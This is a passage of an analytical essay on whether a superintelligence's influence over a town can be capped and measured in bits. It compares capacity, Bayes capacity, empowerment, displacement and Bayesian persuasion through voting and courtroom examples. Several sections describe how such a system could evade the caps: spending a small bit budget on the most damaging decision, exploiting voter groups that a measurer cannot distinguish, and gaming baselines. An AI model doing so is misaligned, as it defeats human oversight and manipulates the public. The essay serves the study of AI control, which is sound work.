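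Capacity could still be calculated by treating the choice of terms as a message, but the rate would be tiny even if the terms shaped the town for a century. If the superintelligence picked its terms from 1,000 possible sets, the choice conveyed at most about 10 bits, once. Spread over a century, that is roughly three billionths of a bit per second, about 30 million times slower than the lowest rate at which the Orange Book called for auditing. The method would also leave out the effect of the superintelligence's existence, which its builders chose.

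Constancy also has to be enforceable to lower the channel's capacity. If the superintelligence keeps its prices fixed by choice and could change them tomorrow, it is sending nothing now but could still use the channel.

### Choosing a baseline

To measure influence by presence, the parties need a baseline. The town as it stood on the day of signing would be a poor choice because towns change on their own. Krakovna and colleagues tested this type of baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a robot lost points for any difference from the starting state, so it took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. A superintelligence under a similar rule would have a reason to stop the townspeople from changing anything.

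A better baseline is how events would otherwise have unfolded. The parties could compare the town with one where no superintelligence ever existed, one where the superintelligence falls silent from today, or one where it follows a published default. The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose the superintelligence has departed slightly from its usual terms, and the council's actual chance of building the hospital this year is 20%.

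| Baseline | Chance of a hospital under the baseline | Measured influence | Can anyone know the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence ever existed | 60% | 40 points | Only roughly, and less well as time passes |
| It falls silent from today | 95% | 75 points | Partly, from trial pauses |
| It follows its published conduct | 25% | 5 points | Fairly well, from experience under the published terms |

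#### No superintelligence ever existed

This baseline is the most complete because it counts steering, side effects, anticipated reactions and mere presence. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version of it for low-impact AI, with two precautions to make it workable. First, they send the signal that turns on the AI through a wire in an unstable gas, which leaves a tiny chance that the AI stays off and makes it meaningful to ask what would happen if it did. Second, they seal the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is active, and any visible impact comes from its decisions rather than its existence. The town can't use the second precaution, because it would almost certainly notice a superintelligence it was trading with. Armstrong and Levinstein also admit that people would probably try again if the signal failed, so the comparison may be between having the AI today and having it next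 week.

It is also unclear which world without a superintelligence the parties should imagine. Perhaps nobody could work out how to build one, or governments banned it, or a war destroyed the chip factories. The town might have a fine hospital in one of these worlds and be in ruins in another. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues more generally that choosing which of countless alternative worlds are "most similar" to ours has ethical implications that psychology can't settle. The town and the superintelligence would each have a stake in which world is chosen.

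Better forecasting would help only up to a point. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose asking a predictive AI what would happen if its own output had no influence on the world. They caution that if the imagined situation contradicts the AI's data, any probability could appear valid. After thirty years of trade, almost every record in the town would contradict the assumption that no superintelligence had ever existed.

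Other towns could provide evidence. According to *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), an analyst who cannot rerun events in a simulator can make meaningful counterfactual claims about an agent only by drawing on knowledge of similar agents. But towns that do not trade with the superintelligence may not be a suitable comparison group, because their inhabitants also know about it and may be planning around it.

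This baseline could be dangerous as a target for the superintelligence's behaviour. In another simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, a robot earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back to break because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. If the superintelligence's medicines had ended an epidemic, the survivors would count as a departure from the baseline, and the superintelligence could reduce its measured influence by withdrawing the medicines. *Low impact agency* adds that reversing an old change may do severe harm because people have since made decisions that rely on that change.

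#### It falls silent from today

This baseline doesn't require imagining a different past. It includes the effects of anything the superintelligence does from now on and leaves out the effects of what it has already done. It also largely leaves out influence by presence, because the townspeople would remember the silent superintelligence and wonder whether it was coming back. The town could learn something about this baseline by asking for a pause in trade, but a week-long pause while the pharmacy is still full would reveal little about the effects of a permanent stop.

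The larger problem is that silence can do harm. *Low impact agency* gives the example of a self-driving car about to enter a bend, where doing nothing means a crash. The town would be in a similar position if its medicines stopped arriving, so it would almost certainly build a hospital. With silence as the baseline, the superintelligence's measured influence would be large if it kept delivering medicines and zero if it abandoned its patients.

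Delayed effects can also go uncounted if the parties reset the baseline after each act. Suppose a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes the robot's act, so the breakage does not count. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by projecting events forward with and without the act. The town would need the same kind of projection for a loan due in ten years, and would have to trust whoever made the forecast.

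#### It follows a published default conduct

The superintelligence could publish its prices, its delivery dates and its responses to decisions the town might make. It might state, for example, that it will pay any water tax up to a certain rate and keep buying. Only the effects of departing from these published terms would then count as influence. Both sides could check the superintelligence's conduct against the terms, and the town would know from experience what living under them was like. The council would also misjudge the superintelligence's reactions less often, because it would have less need to guess them.

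This baseline works well with a limit on capacity because the terms fix most of the superintelligence's conduct and the limit applies to the discretion that remains. Writing the terms is difficult. Krakovna and colleagues note that following the road would be a better default for a car than doing nothing, but that such defaults are hard to define. A trading partner's default conduct would have to cover many more situations than a car's.

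It also leaves out the influence of the terms themselves. In the hospital example, 35 of the 40 points come from the superintelligence being present and following its published terms, and only 5 come from its departures from them. If the terms warned that the works would close if the tax rose above 2%, that threat would not count as influence.

The parties would therefore need two comparisons. They could use the published conduct as the baseline for a cap, and separately judge whether the terms are acceptable compared with having no superintelligence in the town. The second comparison will be rough, but the townspeople can make it best while they still remember life before the works opened. They should also help draft the terms, since a superintelligence that wrote them alone could influence the town through the terms themselves, which the cap would not cover.

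## How could the capacity of influence be measured?

Published terms would give the parties a baseline, but they would still need a unit for the influence that departures from those terms could have. Several fields offer units, and these can give figures that differ a hundredfold on the same facts. Most of the formulas come from work on measuring leaks of secret information. *Quantification of Integrity*, by Clarkson and Schneider, describes contamination, the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs, as the dual of leakage, so the same mathematics applies with the direction reversed.

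As a test case, suppose 101 people in the town vote on the new water tariff, and each of them, left alone, would be equally likely to vote yes or no. The superintelligence can move each person's chance of voting yes to 60% or 40%, perhaps by choosing which of two true facts to mention when the person asks about the tariff. The voters decide independently.

If the superintelligence pushes everyone towards yes, the expected number of yes votes is 60.6, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The tariff fails only if it gets 50 yes votes or fewer, about two standard deviations below the expected number. The superintelligence therefore gets the result it wants 97.9% of the time.

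### Shannon capacity

If $X$ is the push and $Y$ the vote, the Shannon capacity of a single voter is

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

For a yes/no channel that goes wrong 40% of the time, this comes to

$$C = 1 - H(0.4) = 1 - 0.971 = 0.029 \text{ bits},$$

where $H(0.4)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 40% of the time. Someone who saw a single ballot would learn almost nothing about which way the superintelligence had pushed. To send long messages reliably through such voters, it would need about 34 of them for each bit.

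To turn this into a rate, one has to bring in time. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, divide the information by the average time $E(T)$ that a symbol takes:

$$C_t = \max_{p(x)} \frac{I(X;Y)}{E(T)}.$$

The sender maximises the whole fraction, since a mix of symbols that carries more information may also take longer to send.

A rate in bits per second is a good measure for a program that leaks a large file, the typical worry in the 1980s, but a poor one for political influence, because important decisions are rare. The result of a yes/no vote carries at most one bit, so a superintelligence that settled an election every four years would send no more than eight billionths of a bit per second.

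### A channel with zero capacity that still delivers

Capacity describes what happens in the long run, and Moskowitz and Kang give an example in which the long run is beside the point. Their channel has no noise, but it slows down. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and the $n$th takes $2^{n-1}$. Sending $n$ bits therefore takes $1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^{n-1} = 2^n - 1$ ticks, and the capacity is

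$$C_t = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{n}{2^n - 1} = 0.$$

Yet every bit arrives without error, and the first four take only 15 ticks. If a tick is one second, the channel delivers 10 bits in 17 minutes and 20 bits in 12 days, though 30 bits would take 34 years. Another of their channels delivers 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise afterwards, so its capacity is also zero. The same would be true of an adviser who spoke only once, just before the vote that founded the town.

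Moskowitz and Kang's remedy is the small message criterion. It specifies which covert messages are tolerable in a system by their length of $n$ bits, the time $\tau$ within which they are sent, and their fidelity $\rho$, meaning how accurately they get through. They wanted designers to use the criterion together with capacity, and to tighten it when the messages at stake were more sensitive.

In the tariff vote, the superintelligence sends one bit in one day with a fidelity of 98%. This would violate a rule against sending one-bit messages within a day at more than 75% fidelity if the parties applied the rule to the result of the vote. If they applied it to each voter separately, the superintelligence would be within the limit, because a single vote goes its way only 60% of the time.

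The criterion also has gaps. Moskowitz and Kang did not quantify it, and it provides no way to compare, say, three bits at 70% fidelity with one bit at 95%. It also ignores influence that builds up slowly, so they kept capacity as well. But its form suits a decision that people make once. The parties would name the decision, the period before it and the degree of control they could accept.

### Total bits over a period

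A cap on the total is simpler. The total is the sum of the capacities of all the uses in a period. Schroeder de Witt's customer had such a cap, since her monthly bills could leak at most 120 bits a year. For the 101 ballots, the total is $101 \times 0.029$, or 2.9 bits.

Carrara and Adams (2016), in *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels*, distinguish systems that a small, fixed amount of information can compromise from systems that only a sufficiently fast, continuous flow can compromise. This distinction helps identify when a total is the better choice. They doubt that Shannon capacity is the right measure of risk for the first kind of system, and propose steganographic capacity instead. A town with a vote next week is a system of the first kind.

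The total also depends on how the flow grows over time. In *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, Mestel (2019) proved that in a deterministic system with finitely many states, where both parties keep acting and reacting, the total can grow only in proportion to time or to the logarithm of time. In the logarithmic case, doubling the time adds only a fixed amount. He interprets linear growth as dangerous and logarithmic growth as safe, and gives an efficient procedure to tell them apart.

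Calling logarithmic growth "safe" is too generous for some purposes. The channel that slows down has delivered about $\log_2(t+1)$ bits after $t$ ticks, so it leaks a four-bit secret in 15 seconds. Mestel's result also leaves the town's case open, because people do not respond deterministically and he lists probabilistic systems as an unsolved problem.

The length of the period matters as well. A budget of 12 bits a year would let the superintelligence use one bit a month, or all 12 in the week before an election.

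### Bayes capacity

The average leak can mislead when the stakes depend on a single attempt. Mestel repeats an example by Smith, in which a system reveals an entire secret one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. If the secret is a 64-bit key, an attacker's chance of knowing it rises from one in 18 quintillion to one in eight. Yet the average leak is only 8 bits, which leaves 56 bits of uncertainty and so sounds secure.

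Researchers in quantitative information flow, the field that puts numbers on leaks, therefore measure how much an output improves a single guess. Bayes capacity, also called min-capacity, is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the output can raise the chance of guessing the input. Mestel credits the formula to Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, in *Quantitative notions of leakage for one-try attacks*:

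$$C_{\text{Bayes}} = \log_2 \sum_y \max_x p(y \mid x).$$

The sum has a natural meaning for influence. For each outcome $y$, one finds the highest probability that any act $x$ can give it, and then adds these probabilities together. If the acts make no difference, the sum is 1 and the capacity is zero. If the sender can guarantee whichever of $k$ outcomes it likes, the sum is $k$. For one voter the sum is $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$, and

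$$C_{\text{Bayes}} = \log_2 1.2 = 0.26 \text{ bits}.$$

If somebody drew the desired vote from a hat, the superintelligence would get it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a bystander, which gives the factor of 1.2.

The parties can use Bayes capacity without knowing what the sender or the receiver wants, so it would suit a town that doesn't know its neighbour's aims. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) calls it the most robust estimate of leakage because it equals the largest leakage possible under any starting belief and any way of scoring guesses. The paper adds that some scenario always reaches this maximum, so the figure is not needlessly high.

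Bayes capacity is still an average over outcomes, so it can hide a large change in the probability of a rare event. Suppose one act by the superintelligence would raise the chance of a coup from one in a million to one in a thousand. This adds about 0.001 to the sum, and the Bayes capacity is 0.0014 bits. *Beyond Epsilon* (2026) distinguishes such average-case measures from max-case capacity, which depends on the largest ratio between an outcome's probabilities under two different acts. Here the ratio is 1,000, or about 10 bits. A ratio cap would limit the factor by which influence may raise any event's probability above its baseline.

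### Empowerment

The measures so far began as measures of channels. Empowerment began as a measure of an agent. It is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to what happens later. In the original definition, which Klyubin and colleagues published in 2005, an agent in state $s_t$ chooses $n$ actions and then the state $S_{t+n}$ results:

$$\mathcal{E}(s_t) = \max_{p(a_1, \ldots, a_n)} I(A_1, \ldots, A_n ; S_{t+n} \mid s_t).$$

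*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one because the driver can bring about more outcomes.

*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) points out that the original formula needs an agent that can produce and carry out all $n$ actions without feedback. A superintelligence would surely adjust as it went along. Capdepuy's later version allows for this by using directed information, which counts only influence that runs forward in time:

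$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i} ; O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

$A_{1:i}$ stands for the first $i$ actions and $O_i$ for the $i$th observation. Each term in the sum measures how much the actions so far would help someone who already knew the earlier observations to predict the next one. Empowerment is the maximum of this sum over all the ways the agent could behave.

In the tariff vote, the superintelligence's empowerment depends on which later state the parties choose to measure. It is 0.029 bits over a single ballot and 2.9 bits over all 101 ballots. Over the result it is 0.85 bits, because the superintelligence can try for either a yes or a no but gets the opposite result 2.1% of the time.

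Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity as the extent to which its observations can shape its actions, and prove that it is identical to the empowerment of the agent's environment. If the superintelligence and the townspeople are treated as each other's environment, the superintelligence's empowerment over the townspeople can also be calculated as their plasticity, so a limit on that empowerment would be a limit on how far the superintelligence could mould them.

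A person can have high empowerment but little power to attain their goals, so measuring people's empowerment is not a reliable way to check that they have kept their power. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, a paper from November 2026, gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. Under one arrangement, a robot blocks every goal but leaves seven useless switches working. At each step the person can flip one switch or leave them all alone, which makes eight options, so the person's empowerment is $3 \log_2 8 = 9$ bits. Under the other arrangement, the switches don't work and the person can attain any of the goals with certainty, but empowerment is only 3.7 bits. A robot that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore choose the first arrangement, even though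 it blocks every goal.

The paper also examines goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. Suppose there are two goals and the person gets the intended one 90% of the time. If someone swaps the controls so that aiming for either goal produces the other, the person never gets what they want, but the observer still learns 0.9 bits about the goal, the same as before.

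A person's ability to attain their goals sets a minimum for goal revelation, and empowerment sets a maximum. Low empowerment therefore implies that a person has little power, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee that they have much. In simulations of 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation only 57.8% of the time, even though the design excluded both useless switches and swapped controls.

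The same weakness would make a cap on the superintelligence needlessly strict if the cap were measured in empowerment. Empowerment includes influence over the colour of the medicine boxes as well as the price of the medicine. Unless the parties counted only the later states that mattered, the superintelligence could exceed its limit without affecting anything people cared about.

### Displacement

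Displacement is how far the actual probabilities of events have moved from the baseline. The usual measure is total variation distance. If $P$ gives the probabilities with the influence and $Q$ gives them under the baseline, then

$$D(P,Q) = \max_E |P(E) - Q(E)| = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|,$$

where $E$ ranges over all events. It is the largest change in the probability of anything. For one voter, the chance of a yes goes from 50% to 60%, so the displacement is 0.1.

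The result depends on which events the parties include. The chance that the tariff passes goes from 50% to 98%, a displacement of 0.48. If the parties include every pattern of ballots, the most affected event is that at least 56 people vote yes. Its probability rises from 16% to 85%, a displacement of 0.69.

Oberman measures an adviser's power by the largest displacement that any policy of messages could produce. In his model, a person follows the advice with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway, so the displacement in one step can't exceed $\varepsilon$. Suppose each voter has a 50% chance of voting yes, and a superintelligence advises them to vote yes. If they follow its advice with probability 0.2, the chance of a yes rises to $0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 60\%$. The displacement is 0.1, half of $\varepsilon$, because half of those who followed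 the advice would have voted yes without it. Oberman includes the person's action as well as the situation that follows it, since an adviser may control what someone does without changing the situation that results.

Restricting influence to one direction can reduce capacity without reducing displacement. If the superintelligence could raise a voter's chance to 60% but could not lower it, displacement would still be 0.1. Shannon capacity would fall by three quarters, from 0.029 to 0.007 bits, because 60% is harder to distinguish from 50% than from 40%. In the extreme case, where the superintelligence's conduct never varies, capacity is zero but displacement may be large.

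The parties would also have to say whether they meant actual or possible displacement. A superintelligence that pushed nobody would have an actual displacement of zero but could still decide the vote. Oberman's measure covers what the adviser could do, so it is better suited to a cap set in advance.

### Why the figures disagree

In a larger electorate, a much smaller push has the same effect. With 10,001 voters, raising each voter's probability of choosing a candidate by one percentage point makes that candidate win about 98% of the time.

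| | 101 voters, 10-point push | 10,001 voters, 1-point push |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon capacity per voter | 0.029 bits | 0.00029 bits |
| Bayes capacity per voter | 0.26 bits | 0.029 bits |
| Displacement per voter | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Shannon capacity of all ballots | 2.9 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Bayes capacity of all ballots | 26.6 bits | 286 bits |
| Chance of the result the sender wants | 98% | 98% |

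Shannon capacity falls faster than displacement or Bayes capacity as the push gets smaller. If the superintelligence moves each voter by a small amount $\delta$, the displacement per voter is $\delta$, Bayes capacity is $\log_2(1 + 2\delta)$, or roughly $2.9\delta$, and Shannon capacity is roughly $2.9\delta^2$. A push one tenth as large therefore cuts displacement and Bayes capacity to about a tenth, but Shannon capacity to about a hundredth. The square appears because a slightly biased vote is very weak evidence about the push, and Shannon capacity averages over the many cases in which that evidence is misleading.

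A majority vote adds up these weak effects. With $n$ voters, the push adds $n\delta$ yes votes on average, while random variation shifts the count by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{n}$. The superintelligence's odds depend on the ratio of the two, $2\delta\sqrt{n}$, and so on $n\delta^2$. The same quantity also determines the Shannon capacity of all the ballots together, which is why that capacity is 2.9 bits in both columns.

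In this example, total Shannon capacity tracks control of the result best, although Shannon capacity per voter looks the most harmless. The superintelligence uses the 2.9 bits inefficiently, sending every voter the same one-bit message so that the majority will get it right. The 286 bits of Bayes capacity are the logarithm of the huge factor by which an observer could improve a guess at the complete list of pushes. But the voters care only about who wins, and the Bayes capacity over the result is 0.97 bits in a town of 101.

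Whether the parties measure influence on the election result or on each voter matters more here than which formula they use. All three measures give a high figure for the result and a low one for a single voter. A compact that limited influence person by person could therefore permit influence that settles the election in advance while leaving each voter almost free.

### Why records are not enough

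All these measures require a causal model, which describes what people would do under each act the superintelligence could take. The formulas for capacity, Bayes capacity and empowerment contain $p(y \mid x)$ for every possible $x$. The small message criterion depends on how reliably the sender could get a message through if it tried, and displacement depends on the probabilities under a baseline that may never have occurred. Records cover only the acts the superintelligence actually took. If the medicines have always come on time, the town's archives contain no data on how people vote when the medicines are late.

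Even complete records can fit several accounts of what influences the council. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) defines information flow by what happens when somebody intervenes to set a variable, and gives an abstract example that can be adapted to the town. Suppose a forecast is "wet" or "dry" with equal probability, the superintelligence and the local newspaper both repeat it to the council, and the council always acts on it. The council might follow only the superintelligence, or it might follow both and toss a coin if they ever disagreed. The records would be the same in either case because the superintelligence and the newspaper have never disagreed.

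The same records fit three cases. If the council follows only the superintelligence, the flow from the superintelligence to the council is 1 bit. If the council tosses a coin when the superintelligence and the newspaper disagree, the flow is $\tfrac{3}{4} \log_2 \tfrac{4}{3}$, or 0.31 bits. If it follows only the newspaper, the flow is zero. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to fix what the newspaper prints and vary the superintelligence's advice separately.

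In another of Ay and Polani's examples, two causes always cancel each other out. The outcome never changes, so it correlates with nothing, yet anyone who could change one cause while holding the other fixed would control the outcome completely.

The town also influences the superintelligence, which complicates the measurement. Suppose the superintelligence ships more pipes whenever it sees the council leaning towards a new waterworks. The records will show pipes and waterworks going together, even though the council's leaning prompted the shipments. Abel and colleagues restate a conservation law by which the mutual information between two histories is the sum of the directed information each way. *Directed Information* (2026) shows that the average gap between observing one side's acts and setting them by intervention is exactly the flow that comes back from the other side. Directed information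 can therefore remove the council's share from the records, but it can't remove the effect of an unrecorded common cause, such as a private drought warning that reached both parties.

An experiment would be better evidence. Ay and Polani compare the idea to putting dye in a river and looking for it downstream: the experimenter injects random noise that has no other source and sees where it turns up. The town could use a public lottery to choose the delivery dates for a year, then compare how people voted after early and late deliveries. Ay and Polani warn that information does not add up as water does, so the noise does not directly measure the flow in the undisturbed system. If knowing about the lottery didn't change people's responses, the experiment would still show how they responded to the acts it covered, which is the information needed to calculate capacity.

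Small pushes are hard to detect even in an experiment. Suppose the 10,001 voters agreed to one in which the superintelligence pushed half of them up by one point and half down by one point. The expected difference between the groups would be two points, with a standard error of one point. At the usual standard of statistical significance, the experiment would detect the push only about half the time, even though the same push would decide the vote if applied to everyone in the same direction.

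### When the sender knows more than the measurer

The superintelligence would probably know the voters better than anyone trying to measure its influence. Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* shows how much such knowledge can matter, using a machine with two states, 0 and 1. Any input from any user flips the state, and the receiver sees only the state. If the other users make an odd number of inputs as often as an even number, the sender's signal is lost and the capacity is zero. If the number is even 60% of the time, the capacity is $1 - H(0.6)$, the same 0.029 bits as for the undecided voter. The capacity is a full bit if the receiver knows what the others did, or if the sender knows and chooses its own inputs to compensate.

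Differences between voters may hide a similar channel. Suppose half of the voters become ten percentage points more likely to vote yes when the superintelligence praises the tariff and ten points less likely when it criticises the tariff, while the other half do the reverse. A measurer who can't tell the two groups apart will find that 50% vote yes whatever the superintelligence does, and will calculate zero for Shannon capacity, Bayes capacity and displacement. A superintelligence that knows which group each voter belongs to can praise the tariff to one group, criticise it to the other, and win 98% of the time.

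Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, derive Bayes capacity in a different way, call it "maximal leakage", and work out how many observations are needed to estimate it. Those observations have to come from the channel that the sender is using. If the measurer leaves out something the sender can see, the estimate may converge on a figure that is too low, however many observations are collected.

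For this reason, an estimate based on people's observed responses is best treated as a lower limit on what the superintelligence could do. An upper limit can come from counting the different actions the superintelligence can take, or the different possible outcomes, which requires no knowledge of people. Shannon capacity, Bayes capacity and empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of either number. If the superintelligence may pick one of eight delivery days each month and has no other discretion, it can send at most 3 bits a month, or 36 bits a year, however well it understands the town.

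Such limits are often loose. Counting gives 101 bits for the 101 ballots, but the capacity is 2.9 bits. The limits also depend on a complete list of acts, which grows quickly if the superintelligence can also choose the hour of delivery or the wording of the invoice. Still, the parties could shorten the list by writing stricter terms, and the town could check them without predicting its own behaviour.

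Displacement has no useful limit of this kind. A choice between two acts carries at most one bit, but it might move the probability of some event from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Oberman's bound helps only if the town knows how often people follow the advice, and the superintelligence may know that better than the town does. The small message criterion is in between, because counting can limit a message's length and the terms can limit its timing, but its fidelity depends on how well the sender can predict people.

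| Measure | What it registers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon capacity | The fastest reliable flow over the long run | Short messages, rare decisions, unvarying presence |
| Total bits over a period | Many small effects added together | How the sender concentrates them within the period |
| Small message criterion | Control of a particular decision by a particular date | Slow accumulation, messages just below the threshold |
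| Bayes capacity | The sender's improved chance of getting a randomly chosen outcome | Large relative changes in rare events, unvarying presence |
| Empowerment | Everything the sender could bring about, with feedback | Whether any of it matters to people |
| Displacement | Distance from the baseline, including the effect of presence | How much choice the sender has over the direction |

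## Does a limit on bits limit harm?

A limit on bits does not limit harm if the sender can choose how to use them, because a few bits put to their most damaging use may do as much harm as many. Capping how much the sender can raise the probability of any event does bound expected harm, but it would also limit some of the benefits people want from a superintelligence.

### Spending a small budget on what matters most

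Lampson's customer could be sure that a year of bills leaked at most 120 bits. Schroeder de Witt argues that she can infer little about the damage from this limit once the service and its owner can reason. An ordinary program would not favor any part of her records, so its 120 bits would probably be a meaningless fragment. A strategic sender, which chooses what to transmit for its effect, would look for the fact that could hurt her most. That might be whether she is likely to default on a loan, which the sender can report in one bit.

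The owner also has to know which question the bit answers. According to Schroeder de Witt, two reasoning parties share a lot of background knowledge, and some facts stand out to both as the obvious ones to report. Game theorists call this unspoken agreement a Schelling point. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main station without having arranged it. If the service and its owner arrive at the same question in this way, the channel has to carry only the answer.

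Even if this is just data compression, which Shannon's theory has always allowed, a small leak doesn't guarantee small harm, because the sender may single out the worst thing to send. Schroeder de Witt accepts that the bound on the leak itself still holds, since capacity already covers every possible code. He acknowledges that researchers in quantitative information flow knew that leakage and harm can diverge. But in their models the analyst specifies in advance what the adversary stands to gain, while his agents find the most damaging use of the leak themselves.

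The same problem arises when the bits carry influence. If a compact allowed the superintelligence 12 bits a year, the superintelligence could use them to influence the colour of the town's buses and the opening hours of the library. It could also use one of them to influence whether the town sells its water rights.

### Three conditions that would restore the guarantee

Schroeder de Witt lists three conditions, any one of which would let the customer infer that a small leak does little harm: the sender is not strategic, the two parties share too little knowledge for a harmful fact to stand out to both, or the capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them. A superintelligence would make all three hard to meet.

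A superintelligence would be strategic almost by definition, since it can foresee what its choices lead to. Schroeder de Witt allows that an agent's goals might keep it from harmful actions, but if people could confirm this about a superintelligence, they would hardly need a cap. A partial solution is to put a simple program between the two sides. If the townspeople can read the program and it handles every order from the published price list, the sender they deal with from day to day has no strategy. The superintelligence could still influence them through its choice of program and through any business the program doesn't handle.

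A lack of common knowledge would offer even less protection. The service and its owner need common knowledge because the owner has to interpret the bit, but the townspeople don't have to interpret one. To turn voters against the council with late medicines, the superintelligence only has to predict that the delays will annoy them. It would need common knowledge with an accomplice on the council, but anyone who speaks its language and reads the same newspaper already shares plenty with it. Schroeder de Witt says it is far from clear what instruments could control such knowledge.

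The remaining option is to lower the capacity. A sender with less than one bit cannot answer a yes/no question with certainty if both answers are equally likely, but many damaging facts have less than one bit of entropy. If an illness affects one person in a hundred, the entropy of whether a particular person has it is only 0.08 bits, and the cap would have to be below that. The parties would also have to identify the most harmful question available to the superintelligence, which might think of questions they had not. Schroeder de Witt concludes that, against a strategic sender, making the capacity low enough amounts to removing the channel, because the sender will use any remaining capacity on the fact that matters.

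He adds that ordinary limits do work where the harm is spread over many bits. If the customer's only worry is that a competitor will copy her database of a million records, a leak of 120 bits a year hardly matters. The town's building code might be a similar case. Suppose it has 2,000 clauses, and the superintelligence could profit only by tailoring each one to market conditions that change every year. It would need up to 2,000 bits a year. A choice among eight delivery days each month gives it 36 bits a year, so it could tailor very little of the code. But the limit protects the town only against harm that requires a separate choice for each clause. One bit might be enough to make every clause a little stricter or a little laxer, just as the superintelligence could push every voter the same way on the water tariff.

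How much a bit can do also depends on how people set up their institutions. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* discusses a related question, how much extra control an agent can gain by learning one more bit about the world. The gain can be arbitrarily large, but only where the world already contains something like a lock, which gives a great deal to whoever has the key. A town charter that lets the mayor take over all the council's powers by signing one emergency order is a similar lock, because an enormous amount depends on a single decision. The townspeople could instead require several votes, months apart, so that anyone who wanted to misuse those powers would have to influence each vote.

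### What 0.28 bits can do in a courtroom

Even a cap below the entropy of the harmful question may be too high. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

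His best investigation has two possible results. Out of every 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 of the guilty and for 30 of the 70 innocent, and it clears the other 40. When it points to guilt, the defendant is guilty exactly half the time, so the judge convicts. She convicts 60 defendants in 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

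The amount of information is small. Before the investigation, the judge's uncertainty about a defendant is $H(0.3) = 0.88$ bits. A result that points to guilt leaves her with a full bit of uncertainty, and a result that clears the defendant leaves none. The investigation therefore conveys

$$I = 0.88 - (0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0) = 0.28 \text{ bits}.$$

| Investigation | Bits per case | Convictions per 100 | Wrongful convictions | Correct verdicts |
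|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 0.28 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Full disclosure | 0.88 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The 0.28 bits are well below the 0.88 bits of entropy in the question of guilt, yet they are enough to move the judge from convicting nobody to convicting most defendants. She gets 70 verdicts right either way. A cap of half a bit per case would allow the prosecutor's investigation but forbid full disclosure, which uses the most bits and leads to no wrongful convictions.

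The prosecutor does not need to lie or to have a gullible judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can gain in this way whenever the receiver would not already do what the sender wants and a slight change in her beliefs would not alter her decision. Many town council decisions meet both conditions. Suppose the council replaces a water main only if it is at least 50% likely to be cracked, and the superintelligence sells replacement mains. It could offer a test that detects every cracked main but also flags many sound ones. Publishing the test's error rates would not remove the influence, because the prosecutor's method works even on a judge who knows exactly how he investigates.

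### Persuasion with fewer messages

Later work has studied how much a sender can still persuade with fewer messages. In an example from *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017), a firm wants investors to approve as many of its projects as possible. Half the projects are good. An approved project earns the investors 1 if it is good and loses them 7 if it is bad, so they approve only projects that are at least seven-eighths likely to be good. With one yes/no message per project, the firm can get 57.1% of its projects approved.

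Now suppose the firm has only one message for every two projects. If it ignores half the projects and reports on the rest, approvals drop to 28.6%. Sending one message about each pair of projects raises that to 33.3%. With enough projects, the firm can encode them all together and get as close as it likes to 51.9%. Halving the messages therefore reduces approvals by about a tenth. Part of the reason is that the firm's best unrestricted strategy conveys only 0.69 bits per project, so it never needed the whole bit.

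A tighter cap would reduce the prosecutor's influence in the courtroom, but it has to be far below one bit to make that influence small. By the same formula, if he has many cases and can convey an average of only 0.1 bits about each, he can still get convictions in about 42% of them. At 0.01 bits, he can get convictions in about 7%.

A shortage of messages matters more when the sender has many options. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) considers a retailer that recommends one of $n$ products but can send only $k$ different messages. If the products look alike to the customer beforehand, the retailer can always earn at least $k/n$ of what it would earn with unrestricted messages, and in some cases it can earn no more than that. With 32 products, it needs five bits to be able to recommend any of them. One bit allows only two messages,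 so the retailer may earn only a sixteenth as much. This supports Schroeder de Witt's point about harm that is spread out, because a limit on messages constrains a sender that needs to make fine distinctions.

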